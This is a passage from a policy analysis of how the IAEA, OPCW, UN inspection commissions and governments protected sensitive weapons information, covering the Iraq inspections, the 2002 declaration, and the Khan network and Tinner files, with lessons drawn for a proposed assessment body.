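Under the regulation, a request to keep a document from the American public is separate from a request that the IAEA not hold it. Granting one doesn't settle the other, and an operator who wants both must refer specifically to section 75.13. This is sensible, because a plant's owner may be content for international inspectors to hold a drawing but not want it made public.

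Where the safeguards agreements allow, the regulation also lets the NRC go further and decide that the IAEA may neither receive nor examine certain information. The United States has nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards voluntarily, so it probably has more freedom to refuse than a state that must accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On-premises examination has the same drawbacks here as at the OPCW. Inspectors must make another visit to recheck a drawing, and the state might show them a different one. An agency seal on the cabinet would help guard against substitution, but the state could still refuse inspectors entry. If relations with the state have broken down, the agency has only its inspectors' notes and memories, and it may need the drawing most then. The option covers only design information, and states must still send their regular accounts of nuclear material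 to Vienna.

### Inside the Secretariat

More than 900 people from 95 countries work on safeguards, according to *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*, which Massimo Aparo wrote as head of the agency's Department of Safeguards. Paragraph 5 limits each of them to the information their duties require, but it is harder to establish how the Secretariat enforces this. The IAEA's guidance mentions a "comprehensive system of classification and access controls", but its section on protecting information doesn't list the classes or describe who may open what. For more detail, it refers states to a November 2010 security briefing for the Board, which member states can open on the GovAtom website.

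Aparo mentions that the safeguards department finished modernising its information technology in 2018, and describes how this benefits the staff's work. The guidance's section on protecting information also doesn't address whether the computers that hold a state's plans have any connection to the internet, which is the important question for a state deciding what to disclose.

More is public about the staff's obligations. During the protocol negotiations in 1996, the Secretariat told governments that every employee takes an oath of service on recruitment, and that it was considering penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the model agreement, a state can reject a proposed inspector or later object to one it had accepted, although repeated refusals that impede inspections are referred to the Board. The Additional Protocol speeds up approval by treating a state's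 silence for three months as consent. While inspectors are in the country, their papers and equipment are immune from search and confiscation.

The IAEA's staff also produce confidential information themselves. For each of a growing number of states, a group of specialists works out the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each would take. The IAEA's 2025 report sorts these routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five) and long term (five or more), and shorter routes receive more inspection. Several levels of management and a departmental committee review the resulting plan before the head of safeguards approves it. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its refined method to 45 states.

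This work is the closest that routine safeguards come to the papers an assessment body would hold. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped to define a model secret facility with standard times for processing material. The agency has explained the general method in public, but paragraph 5 restricts who may see results that draw on a state's own information. Helping to develop the method therefore gave governments no right to see one another's results. An assessment body could also publish its general method and restrict its results, provided that the method is not itself dangerous. A method for estimating how quickly a state could build an enrichment plant can be discussed in general terms, but one for estimating how easily a few people could make a pathogen might reveal much of the answer.

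### What the negotiators disputed

The Secretariat's first two drafts of the Additional Protocol contained no article on confidentiality. Mexico objected in March 1996, and the third draft added a single sentence promising a stringent confidentiality regime. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) traced the debate through the records of Committee 24, the Board committee that negotiated the text from July 1996. No delegate opposed protecting information, but they disagreed about how much of the protection to write into the treaty, who should oversee it, and what should happen to a person who leaked.

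Japan complained in July that the sentence provided for a regime without setting out any mechanism. It pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex of principles and procedures, and asked the Secretariat to devise something comparable. The Secretariat accepted that the article needed more detail. But it argued that practical measures had to stay outside the protocol, because it would constantly be improving them and putting them in a treaty would make them hard to change.

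Several governments wanted the text to deal with individual leakers. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Brazil wanted the agency and the injured state to use all available means against the person responsible. Spain asked the drafters to spell out what the agency itself would owe if it failed. Under the OPCW's rules, prosecution depends on whether some country has a suitable law, and the German proposal would have done the most to close that gap. It would also have required many parliaments to change their criminal codes for the benefit of other countries' companies.

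In October South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules. Brazil pointed out how hard it would be to prosecute an inspector who revealed confidential information after leaving the agency. The objection was fair, but Brazil also tried to use it as a reason to give the agency less information. Rosenthal and his co-authors do not report that the committee resolved the problem.

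At the January 1997 meetings, Britain suggested limiting the article to information the agency acquired through the protocol. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria wanted it to cover information from the older agreements too, and they prevailed. Germany also secured a separate heading for breach procedures, so that the procedures would not be limited to staff discipline.

The final article left nearly everything else to the Secretariat and the Board. It does not create a commission, impose a duty to prosecute, or define what the agency owes after a leak. In March 1997 the Board generally endorsed a Secretariat paper describing the regime and asked for a supplement that took governments' suggestions into account. Further papers followed in November 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2002. The 1998 paper included notices reminding staff of their obligations.

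Governments may have settled for so little partly because they saw no record of failure. Spain told the committee that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, and in 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues still knew of no violation of paragraph 5. Iran, however, has complained under these clauses that the agency leaked its information.

### How the rules differ from the OPCW's

Anyone can read the OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality to learn who may lower a document's classification or when the Director-General must open an investigation. The IAEA publishes its legal duties but leaves most of its procedures in papers for governments. The OPCW has amended its published Policy twice, so the IAEA Secretariat's wish to keep its rules flexible doesn't fully justify withholding them. The IAEA has good reasons to conceal how it protects its computers, because an attacker could use the details,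 but much weaker ones to conceal what an employee may read or what happens after a leak. Without the procedures, a company whose drawing has leaked cannot tell whether the agency broke its own rules.

The agencies differ most over declarations. Every OPCW member has the right to every other member's declarations, whatever their classification, but paragraph 5 prevents the IAEA from circulating states' raw reports among its members, so governments rely on the Secretariat's conclusions. The annual Safeguards Implementation Report gives the results of work under additional protocols in general terms. In the report for 2007, the Secretariat concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 47 of the 82 states with both kinds of agreement. For the other 35, it drew that conclusion only about declared material while it continued its evaluation.

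Even that report is a restricted Board paper. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) invited the Board to release only the safeguards statement and its background and summary. (A copy of the Board paper from May 2020 is nevertheless on the website Arms Control Law.)

The IAEA's arrangement protects secrets better than the OPCW's, because only the state itself and the agency in Vienna hold the state's plans. But the state's neighbours cannot check the agency's reasoning against the original figures, so they have to trust the Secretariat. An assessment body would probably have to accept this drawback, because every extra reader is a risk. It would then need another way for its members to test the staff's judgement, such as a small panel of outside experts with full access.

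The IAEA has no equivalent of the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission for handling disputes, since Korea's proposal failed. But a state with a complaint against the IAEA may have a stronger legal remedy than one with a complaint against the OPCW. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask the Board to consider any question about how the agreement is applied, and can take part in the discussion. If negotiation fails, either side can demand arbitration. The state and the agency each appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If either side stalls, the president of the International Court of Justice can appoint an arbitrator to fill the vacancy. The tribunal's decision binds both parties. When a state accuses the OPCW of a leak, the Confidentiality Commission can only mediate and recommend.

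Since the duty of secrecy is part of the agreement, a dispute over a leak should qualify for arbitration. However, a state cannot take to arbitration a dispute about a Board finding that the agency is unable to verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. A state that complains of leaks while under such a finding might have to separate the two disputes, which the agency's lawyers could make difficult. The three arbitrators would also need to see at least enough of the disputed information to judge the damage.

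The model agreement also leaves more room for compensation than the OPCW's annex, which rules out the organisation's liability for leaks by its staff. Paragraph 17 requires claims between the state and the agency for damage from safeguards, except damage from a nuclear accident, to be settled under international law. The Secretariat cited this paragraph in 1996 when governments asked what would happen after a breach. The paragraph does not set the amount or the standard of proof, and a company would need its government to bring the claim.

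The OPCW's rules on reporting breaches are clearer than the IAEA's. Its Director-General must include breaches in an annual report to the member states. Japan wanted the IAEA to report to its Board every year on how the confidentiality regime was working. The committee settled on periodic review instead, and when the Board approved the protocol it asked the Director General to keep it "periodically informed". Article 15 requires neither an annual nor a public count of breaches. The IAEA could therefore comply fully with the article and still leave a government outside the Board, or a company whose drawings it holds, with no regular way to learn that someone else's secrets had leaked.

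## Iraq's weapons files, 1991 to 2007

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Other states have agreements with the OPCW and the IAEA that keep disclosure to a minimum, but Iraq had lost a war and could not bargain for such limits. The inspectors' job was to learn everything about the programmes, including how close Iraq had come to a nuclear bomb. Over sixteen years they collected weapons knowledge that routine inspections would never produce.

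### UNSCOM and the governments that helped it

The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and gave the nuclear programme to the IAEA, which formed a special team for Iraq. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, lists UNSCOM's tools: inspecting sites, destroying banned items, monitoring civilian equipment with military uses, investigating purchases, and controlling imports and exports.

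Neither body had spies or enough people who knew how to build such weapons, so governments gave them intelligence and lent them specialists. The Los Angeles Times article *Few to See Full Iraqi Report* quotes Jonathan Tucker, a former inspector, as saying that companies also helped, on the condition that UNSCOM not name them publicly. UNSCOM therefore owed confidentiality to its helpers as well as to Iraq.

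UNSCOM needed the help because Iraq concealed so much. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who later led the inspectors, recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002) that between 1991 and 1998 Iraq had submitted many declarations that it called full, final and complete. Much in them proved wrong, incomplete or unsupported. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector found an Iraqi air force document on the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran, but Iraqi officials took it back before it could be copied, and the UN did not get it until late 2002. Examining documents on their owner's premises carries the same risk of losing access to them.

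### The eavesdropping affair

UNSCOM suspected that Iraqi security units were moving manuals and weapons materials around the country to hide them from inspectors. Time magazine reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine major, travelled to Israel and persuaded its intelligence agency, the Mossad, to provide scanners that could pick up the units' radio and mobile phone traffic. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings, so couriers took them to analysis centres in Britain, Israel and the United States, according to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article based on accounts from American and UN officials.

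By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then led UNSCOM, thought the backpacks were too dangerous, because an Iraqi search would have exposed the inspectors wearing them. The volume of recordings had also become a problem. The work continued in 1998 with equipment hidden in Iraq. Lippman and Gellman reported that the whole effort lasted nearly three years, on and off, and targeted the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces.

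The affair became public on 6 January 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work for its own intelligence. The inspectors had left Iraq three weeks earlier, ahead of American and British air raids. The Post also reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, suspected this use. His spokesman replied that Annan had "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence, according to the Global Policy Forum. Butler said, "We have never conducted spying for anybody."

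The Clinton administration then confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio traffic. On 2 March the Post made a more serious allegation, which CBS News summarised in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that American agents posing as UN inspectors had spied on the Iraqi military for three years. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguished this alleged operation from the confirmed one because UNSCOM had not known about it and its purpose was unrelated to finding banned weapons. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all denied knowing of it. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. He said that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM overcome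 Iraq's concealment.

That defence is partly convincing for the confirmed operation. UNSCOM had asked for help with listening, and it listened to the units it suspected of hiding the weapons. But those units also protected Saddam Hussein. A recording that revealed where a truck of documents was going might also reveal the president's movements, and the United States had just bombed his country. Once UNSCOM had sent the recordings to foreign capitals to be decoded, it could not control what else analysts used them for. Butler could therefore have been sincere in denying that UNSCOM spied for anybody, even if a government got what it wanted from the recordings.

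If the March allegation was true, the defence fails, because the operation was espionage under UNSCOM's name, carried out without its knowledge and for no UN purpose.

Most of the blame fell on Butler. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia and China demanded a replacement, while France wanted a new inspection system that did not rely on officials lent by governments. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. For years Iraq had accused inspectors of spying, often to obstruct them, and it could now cite American officials in support.

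### How UNMOVIC differed

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284, which created it, made its staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. The resolution also asked for recruits from as wide a range of countries as possible. UNMOVIC paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue, so it did not have to borrow staff paid by their own governments. In the 41 days after the Council ordered inspections to resume in November 2002, Blix signed more than 145 employment contracts.

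Blix also changed the terms on which UNMOVIC took intelligence. Governments could give it tips but would get no private information in return. It still needed the tips, and Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC would choose some inspection sites using intelligence and defectors' accounts.

These rules dealt with the part of the problem that UNMOVIC could control. A contract cannot stop a determined spy from taking a UN job, but it removes the excuse that an inspector's real employer is a government. The one-way rule had a cost, since a government that gets nothing back has less reason to give. The Los Angeles Times reported in December 2002 that experts were asking whether the United States and Britain could share their intelligence with the inspectors at all without a leak that exposed Iraqi informants. (The IAEA later had similar trouble with intelligence about Iran.)

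### The declaration of December 2002

Resolution 1441, which the Council passed on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq 30 days to declare everything about its weapons programmes. The declaration ran to 11,807 pages, partly because Iraq also had to list civilian sites that could conceivably help to make weapons, such as breweries, hospitals and sewage works. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), a declassified British paper, confirms the page count. The Los Angeles Times counted another 352 pages of supplements and a stack of computer disks.

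On Friday 6 December, all 15 members of the Security Council agreed to wait for their copies of Iraq's weapons declaration until UN experts had screened it for information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon, as Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times. Screening would take seven to ten days. Late that day, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, decided they did not want to wait.

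Iraq handed over the declaration in Baghdad at 8 p.m. on Saturday. A UN official carried it to Cyprus and then to Vienna, where the IAEA collected the nuclear part, about 2,100 pages. Several Council members pressed Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, for copies, but he resisted because he feared that a leak would help other countries learn how to build a nuclear bomb.

By Sunday night the United States had persuaded the other four permanent members, Britain, China, France and Russia, to support giving all five immediate access to the declaration. The Council's president that month, Alfonso Valdivieso of Colombia, announced that it would go to members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation", according to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Iraq by Security Council President* (2002). The United States took the Council's only copy to Washington and duplicated it there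 for the other four, as Linzer reported for the Associated Press.

| Recipient | Version | Date in December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear part, about 2,100 pages | 8 |
| UNMOVIC | Chemical, biological and missile parts | 8 |
| United States | Full text | By 9 |
| Britain, China, France, Russia | Full text, copied in Washington | About a day later |
| Ten elected members | Edited text, 3,000 to 3,500 pages | Late on 17 |

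Blix and nearly 70 inspectors then went through the chemical, biological and missile material to remove what Blix, borrowing a phrase from the press, called "cookbooks for proliferation". They kept the deleted passages in UNMOVIC's confidential files, according to Inter Press Service. The IAEA edited the nuclear part. The five permanent members could suggest cuts until Friday 13 December (UN News, *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration ready*, 2002).

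The IAEA told the Council what it had cut. It listed three categories in *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, a briefing from 19 December:

- information about nuclear weapons technology or how to turn nuclear material into a weapon;
- accounts of Iraq's attempts to develop these things, or to develop sensitive equipment for producing the material;
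- anything that would serve as a shopping list of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it.

It described its cuts as "minimal". The last category protected suppliers as well as the public, so the motives for it are harder to separate. Publishing a supplier's name can help a would-be bomb-maker, but it can also embarrass the government that allowed the sale. Some of these suppliers might have been based in the five states that advised on the cuts.

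The censorship was probably lighter than the page counts suggest. The full declaration ran to almost 12,000 pages. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put the edited version at 3,500 pages, and RFE/RL (2002) put it at 3,000, so the elected members did not receive about three-quarters of the declaration. But Blix had said from the start that UNMOVIC would prepare only the main part, about 3,000 pages, for the whole Council. Most of the missing pages were therefore probably supporting material that the inspectors left out altogether, and the page counts don't show how much weapons information they deleted from the rest.

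### Objections from the elected members

Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, said that the decision contradicted "every kind of logic the Security Council used to work on", according to Dawn. Norway also complained, and Annan called Washington's handling of the document "unfortunate", as MEED reported in *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). The United States replied that it was speeding up the analysis. Powell said that all 15 members would receive "that which we believe it appropriate for all 15 to have", according to RFE/RL, but this did little to calm the members who had not been consulted about what to share.

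Syria sent its edited copy back the day after it arrived and asked for the full one. On 19 December Wehbe attended the Council's closed meeting on the declaration but did not take part, explaining that the elected members could not evaluate a text they had not seen in full, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002). Syria was friendly to Iraq and had political reasons to protest, but its argument didn't depend on them, because the Council was moving towards a decision about war in which each elected member would have a vote.

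The elected members also lost time. Blix opened his assessment that day by saying he hoped it would help those who had had the working version for only one day. The permanent five had had the full text for over a week. UNMOVIC had held the declaration longer than the elected members, but it had learned less than it might have, because the scarce experts needed to understand the document had been "fully occupied preparing the working version".

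The cuts probably hid nothing the elected members needed to judge Iraq's honesty. The main questions were about what Iraq had left out. It had omitted a table on imports of growth media, which it had used to produce anthrax and other biological agents. It had not accounted for 550 mustard gas shells. The nuclear part did not mention its attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which some governments thought were for enriching uranium. Blix and the IAEA could explain all of this without describing how to make a weapon. They also found little new material. The biological part was essentially a rearranged declaration from 1997, and the account of the old nuclear programme matched one from 1998. But members that had seen only the edited text had to take the inspectors' or the US government's word that the cuts did not matter.

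### Access for states that already had the bomb

The Council had in effect sorted its members by whether they had nuclear weapons. PBS (2002) reported Valdivieso's reasoning that only the five big nuclear powers, which are also the Council's permanent members, were equipped to assess the risks in the document. A sensible argument for this is that a country with a large nuclear arsenal gains almost nothing from the notes of a programme that never finished a bomb, while one without nuclear weapons might save years of work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids its nuclear-armed parties to help anyone else obtain nuclear weapons, and giving Syria a full copy would have been hard to reconcile with that.

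The claim about expertise is weaker, because UNMOVIC and the IAEA had the expertise to find the dangerous passages. On Friday the whole Council was content to let them do it, but over the weekend the United States refused to wait.

Having a weapon also doesn't make a government discreet. The Los Angeles Times reported that Russia was believed to have helped Baghdad anticipate UNSCOM's inspections, and that a Russian diplomat had been seen giving an Iraqi diplomat a confidential draft of the Council's resolution that autumn. Russia still received the full declaration. Grading access by possession takes into account whether a reader could do new harm with the information, but not whether the reader would pass it on.

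The test also covered only the nuclear part of the declaration, which described chemical and biological programmes too. International law recognises no class of states entitled to chemical or biological weapons, so being a nuclear power does not establish whether a government should read an account of how Iraq made anthrax.

An assessment body would have this difficulty with most of its papers. If it restricted a paper on engineered pathogens to states that already knew how to make them, a government could qualify only by showing that it had this knowledge, which would invite suspicion that it was breaking the ban on biological weapons. The body would need to choose readers by their need to know and their record of keeping secrets, and to do so before an important paper arrived. The Council's agreement broke down after about two days because the member that most wanted the document was also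 the one the others found hardest to refuse.

### The sealed archive

UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, but the organisation formally existed until 29 June 2007, when the Security Council ended its mandate in *Resolution 1762 (2007)* by 14 votes to none, with one abstention. The Council also told the Secretary-General to keep strict control of any information that could help to spread weapons or that governments had supplied in confidence.

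In the *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), members of the UN Security Council suggested closing "confidential" files for 30 years and "strictly confidential" ones for 60. Ordinary UN records open after 20 years, according to the UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*. The letter gives no starting date, but if the periods run from 2007, they end in 2037 and 2067.

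Even then, the files stay closed unless the Council releases them. The Secretary-General reviews them every five years, consults any government that supplied information in confidence, and may then recommend that the Council release them. The Council decides by a non-objection procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects. An elected member can therefore block a release as effectively as a permanent member can, but only during its two-year term.

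States and international organisations, including the IAEA and the OPCW, can ask for earlier access. The Council wanted a committee of three people to consider each request and send its recommendation to the Council, again for non-objection. In June 2008 the Secretary-General instead described a standing committee with one senior official each from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments. He also reported that the UN had improved security around the building and was creating a secure store inside it, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. Iraq, whose programmes the files describe, would have to apply for access like any other state.

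These periods are fixed, whereas the OPCW's classifications can last indefinitely. Fixed periods suit the names of informants and suppliers better than technical instructions. After 60 years, few informants will still be alive and disclosure will matter little to most suppliers, but a recipe for a nerve agent will still work. For such material, the five-yearly review matters more than the release date, because it requires someone to check the files before anything is released.

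UNMOVIC also left a public account, issuing a summary in 2006 and then the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), which covers the chemical, biological and missile programmes but not the nuclear one. UNMOVIC (2006) wrote the summary "with due regard to proliferation concerns". It describes how Iraq organised its programmes and bought its supplies, and includes lessons for future inspectors. Outsiders can learn from it how the inspections went without seeing the archive. An assessment body could likewise write a public history alongside its restricted papers, while the people who know what to leave out still work there.

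### Captured documents on an American website

American forces also obtained Iraqi weapons papers, among the 48,000 boxes of documents of all kinds that they captured after the invasion. In March 2006 the Bush administration began posting some of the documents on a public website, the Operation Iraqi Freedom Document Portal. Republicans in Congress had pressed for the release, hoping the public would find new evidence of the danger Saddam Hussein had posed before the war.

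Some of the documents gave detailed accounts of Iraq's secret nuclear research before 1991, which weapons experts regarded as a basic guide to building an atom bomb, according to Broad's *Web Archive Is Said to Reveal a Nuclear Guide* (New York Times, 3 November 2006). The US government shut the site the night before the article appeared, after the newspaper had asked about the experts' complaints. The IAEA was among those who had complained, according to *US shuts down 'how to build a nuclear bomb' website* (Cornwell, 2006).

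Officials had reviewed and cleared the documents before posting, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*. Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained two weeks before the shutdown, Broad (2006) reported in *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site*, and officials quickly removed two documents. They left the rest of the site up until a journalist's call led them to close it, although Broad counted roughly a dozen documents that worried nuclear experts. The government had people who could recognise the danger, but apparently they did not have enough say in what went online.

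How much harm this did is uncertain. The Federation, which campaigns against unnecessary secrecy, agreed that governments should protect such data but pointed out that detailed blueprints of working nuclear weapons were already public. Rice, by then secretary of state, defended the decision to post the archive. John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, began reviewing its contents.

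In 2002 the IAEA had cut accounts of Iraq's attempts to develop a nuclear weapon, among other material, from the elected members' copies. The United States received those passages because, as a nuclear power, it was supposed to know how to judge the risk. In 2006 it published the same kind of material online. The IAEA could only complain, because it had no authority over documents that American soldiers had captured.

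## Nuclear weapon designs from the Khan network

The IAEA had more say over two other sets of weapon papers, both from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium and went on to sell the technology abroad. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, say the network had more than 50 key people, and name Libya, North Korea and Iran among the countries it supplied. It dealt mostly in centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but also passed on designs for nuclear weapons. Libya handed over one set of designs, which the agency sealed within weeks. A Swiss family of engineers had the other, and the Swiss authorities took more than six years to decide what to do with it.

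### Libya's drawings

In October 2003 the authorities stopped a German ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The discovery prompted Libya to renounce its weapons programmes that December, according to *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012) by the Bundesstrafgericht, Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court. In January 2004 Libya gave IAEA inspectors drawings of a nuclear weapon. "We have put those drawings under our seal, and they are secure," the agency's chief spokesman, Mark Gwozdecky, said in Fox News' *Libya Gives U.N. Drawings of Nuclear Weapon*, without elaborating.

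American and British experts were in Libya at the same time. The IAEA (2004) told its members that inspectors had listed and sealed the sensitive nuclear items, and that the Americans and British, with Libya's agreement, had helped to take them out of the country. The items left under IAEA supervision and stayed under its seal, so the agency could tell if anyone had opened them, though the seal could not prevent it. The drawings went to the United States, which held them while the agency kept oversight.

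The agency also kept the right to study the papers as evidence. Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004) reported that the agency's specialists examined them to establish when they were printed and where the paper came from. Those details could help to identify the supplier. In March 2004, in a resolution reproduced by the UN Security Council (2004), the agency's Board noted with concern that Libya had acquired documents on designing and making nuclear weapons. The Board could express this concern without seeing the drawings.

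Few of the agency's staff would have been suitable to read the designs, because most came from countries without nuclear weapons. The natural choice was the few who came from nuclear-armed states and had already worked on weapons, but the agency did not identify the readers in its first announcements.

The IAEA's reasons for not taking the drawings to Vienna are partly inferred. It needed to read them to judge what Libya had been doing, but it did not need to own them. If it had kept them at its headquarters in Austria, which has no nuclear weapons, every member that wanted to see them would have known where to ask. Leaving them in the United States did little new harm, by the reasoning that the Security Council had applied to Iraq's declaration. However, the agency had to rely on one powerful member for continued access. It could accept this because the United States also wanted to expose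 Libya and its suppliers, which the agency was investigating.

The seal protected only the copy inside the box. Gwozdecky said in 2004 that the agency would need more information from the supplier and the contractors to be certain that nobody had passed the design to other states. The IAEA (2008) reported that its staff interviewed members of the network in the following years. According to the same report, as quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, "existed in electronic form, enabling easier use and dissemination".

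### The Swiss order of 2007

Some of those electronic files belonged to Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco. The three had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network and trained technicians, and they had also worked for the CIA. Friedrich told the court that a CIA front company had paid the family a million dollars under a contract signed in June 2003.

Swiss prosecutors opened a case against the sons in October 2004 and added the father the next year. The police seized computers, business papers and a large amount of data, and investigators sent 22 requests for help to 17 countries. The prosecutors called in IAEA experts, who identified nuclear weapon plans in the material. In July 2006 the US attorney general told the Swiss justice minister about the plans. That autumn the IAEA indicated that it was not its job to take charge of them.

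Washington suggested giving the plans to a state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, while the Swiss authorities kept access to them so that they could prosecute. This resembled the Libyan arrangement. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, never considered the suggestion, according to *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. Christoph Blocher, the justice minister at the time, later said he had refused an American request to hand over thousands of files, Dawn reported.

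On 14 November 2007 the cabinet used its emergency powers to order the destruction of everything the police had seized from the Tinners, under IAEA supervision. The justice ministry had argued that the danger of the information and Switzerland's treaty obligations and foreign relations outweighed the interest in a proper trial. It expected the case would probably have to be dropped. The order covered far more than the weapon plans because nobody had separated them from the other evidence in time. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives.

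The IAEA sorted material in December 2007, marking papers on weapon design and uranium enrichment as sensitive, and the destruction of files ended on 6 June 2008. Two weeks earlier, according to Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, Swiss president Pascal Couchepin had announced that the government had destroyed the files.

The parliamentary delegation had raised the matter in February 2008 and recommended destroying only the papers that caused a problem under international law, but by then it was too late. In its January 2009 report, it concluded that the order had been disproportionate. Emergency powers require urgency, but the cabinet had first examined the risk sixteen months after the ministry learned of the plans. The delegation also found that there had been no specific threat, that the government could have improved the storage, and that the cabinet had identified no particular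 damage to foreign relations that only destruction could prevent.

Former Bush administration officials gave the New York Times another explanation, according to Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008). They said the United States had urged destruction less to keep the plans from terrorists than to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA. A government can have both motives. There was similar doubt about why the IAEA cut suppliers' names from Iraq's declaration, but the doubt was harder to resolve in Switzerland because nobody could check what the government had destroyed.

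### The binders in the archive

The destruction was also incomplete. In 2006 the federal police had copied their final report on the Tinners, with 39 binders of attachments that included nuclear weapon plans, and offered the prosecutors a set. Somebody in the prosecutors' administration accepted without telling the prosecutor in charge. The set went into an archive room because there was no space elsewhere, and that prosecutor came across it on 16 December 2008.

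The *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of parliament's oversight committees (Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen), concluded that the police and the prosecutors could both have known about the set. But it placed the final responsibility on the director of the Federal Office of Justice, who ran the destruction and should have checked systematically where officials had made, sent and stored copies. More copies had reached two federal courts with the Tinners' appeals. Albright and Rietz also blame the extreme secrecy of the order, which made it hard to search the whole government. Other governments and the IAEA had also received some of the evidence, and the Swiss order did not apply to them.

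IAEA supervision could not solve this problem, because observers can confirm only that officials have destroyed the papers they presented. The observers have to trust the government about what else exists.

This time the cabinet wanted to keep most of the papers for the criminal case. In February 2009 it decided that the IAEA should pick out any papers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Switzerland from having, take them away, and hold them for the Swiss courts. An IAEA expert sorted the binders in March but declined to decide what the treaty required.

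The agency replied on 10 June that Switzerland was responsible for determining its own treaty obligations. It said that, in principle, possessing weapon documents was inconsistent with the commitments of a state without nuclear weapons under its safeguards agreement, but that it mattered how and why the state had obtained them. During a prosecution, the agency advised, only people who strictly needed the documents should see them. Once the prosecution no longer needed them, nothing would justify further access, and destroying them would be safest. The agency added that papers on enrichment were not forbidden, though most states strictly controlled access to them. It again refused to take custody.

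Two weeks later the cabinet decided to destroy the weapon plans before the trial. The justice ministry's announcement, *Affaire Tinner* (Département fédéral de justice et police, 2009), cited the IAEA's view that destruction was safest but left out the condition that the prosecution should be over first. It acknowledged that Switzerland could have given the papers to one of the five recognised nuclear powers, but said the cabinet had chosen destruction for reasons of sovereignty and security.

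| Papers found in 2008 | What the government decided in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Weapon plans: 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates | Replace with sheets describing the pages, then destroy |
| Papers on uranium enrichment | Keep at the justice ministry for supervised reading, with handwritten notes but no copies; destroy after the case |
| Binder 10, on the Tinners' cooperation with American services | Withhold from the criminal case |
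| 24 of the 39 binders | Give to the investigating magistrate |

The magistrate could not put the enrichment papers in his case file, although Swiss law would have let a private company keep the same documents in its office. Binder 10 caused more suspicion. A first correction to the cabinet's decision, which reached the delegation on 2 July, listed the binder for destruction. The delegation's vice-chairman went to the federal police to see it and had to argue for access, although the constitution gave the delegation an absolute right to such information. A second correction then stated that the cabinet had meant only to keep the binder out of the case.

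### The courts against the cabinet

The Federal Criminal Court objected on the day of the decision. It wanted the weapon plans kept until the end of the proceedings, because the descriptive sheets might not be enough for a fair trial. On 8 July it told the investigating magistrate to obtain the papers by force if the cabinet continued to refuse, and to put them under seal to protect their secrecy. The next day the magistrate searched federal police premises with the help of the Bern cantonal police. He did not get the papers, but he took a safe that he thought contained the keys to them.

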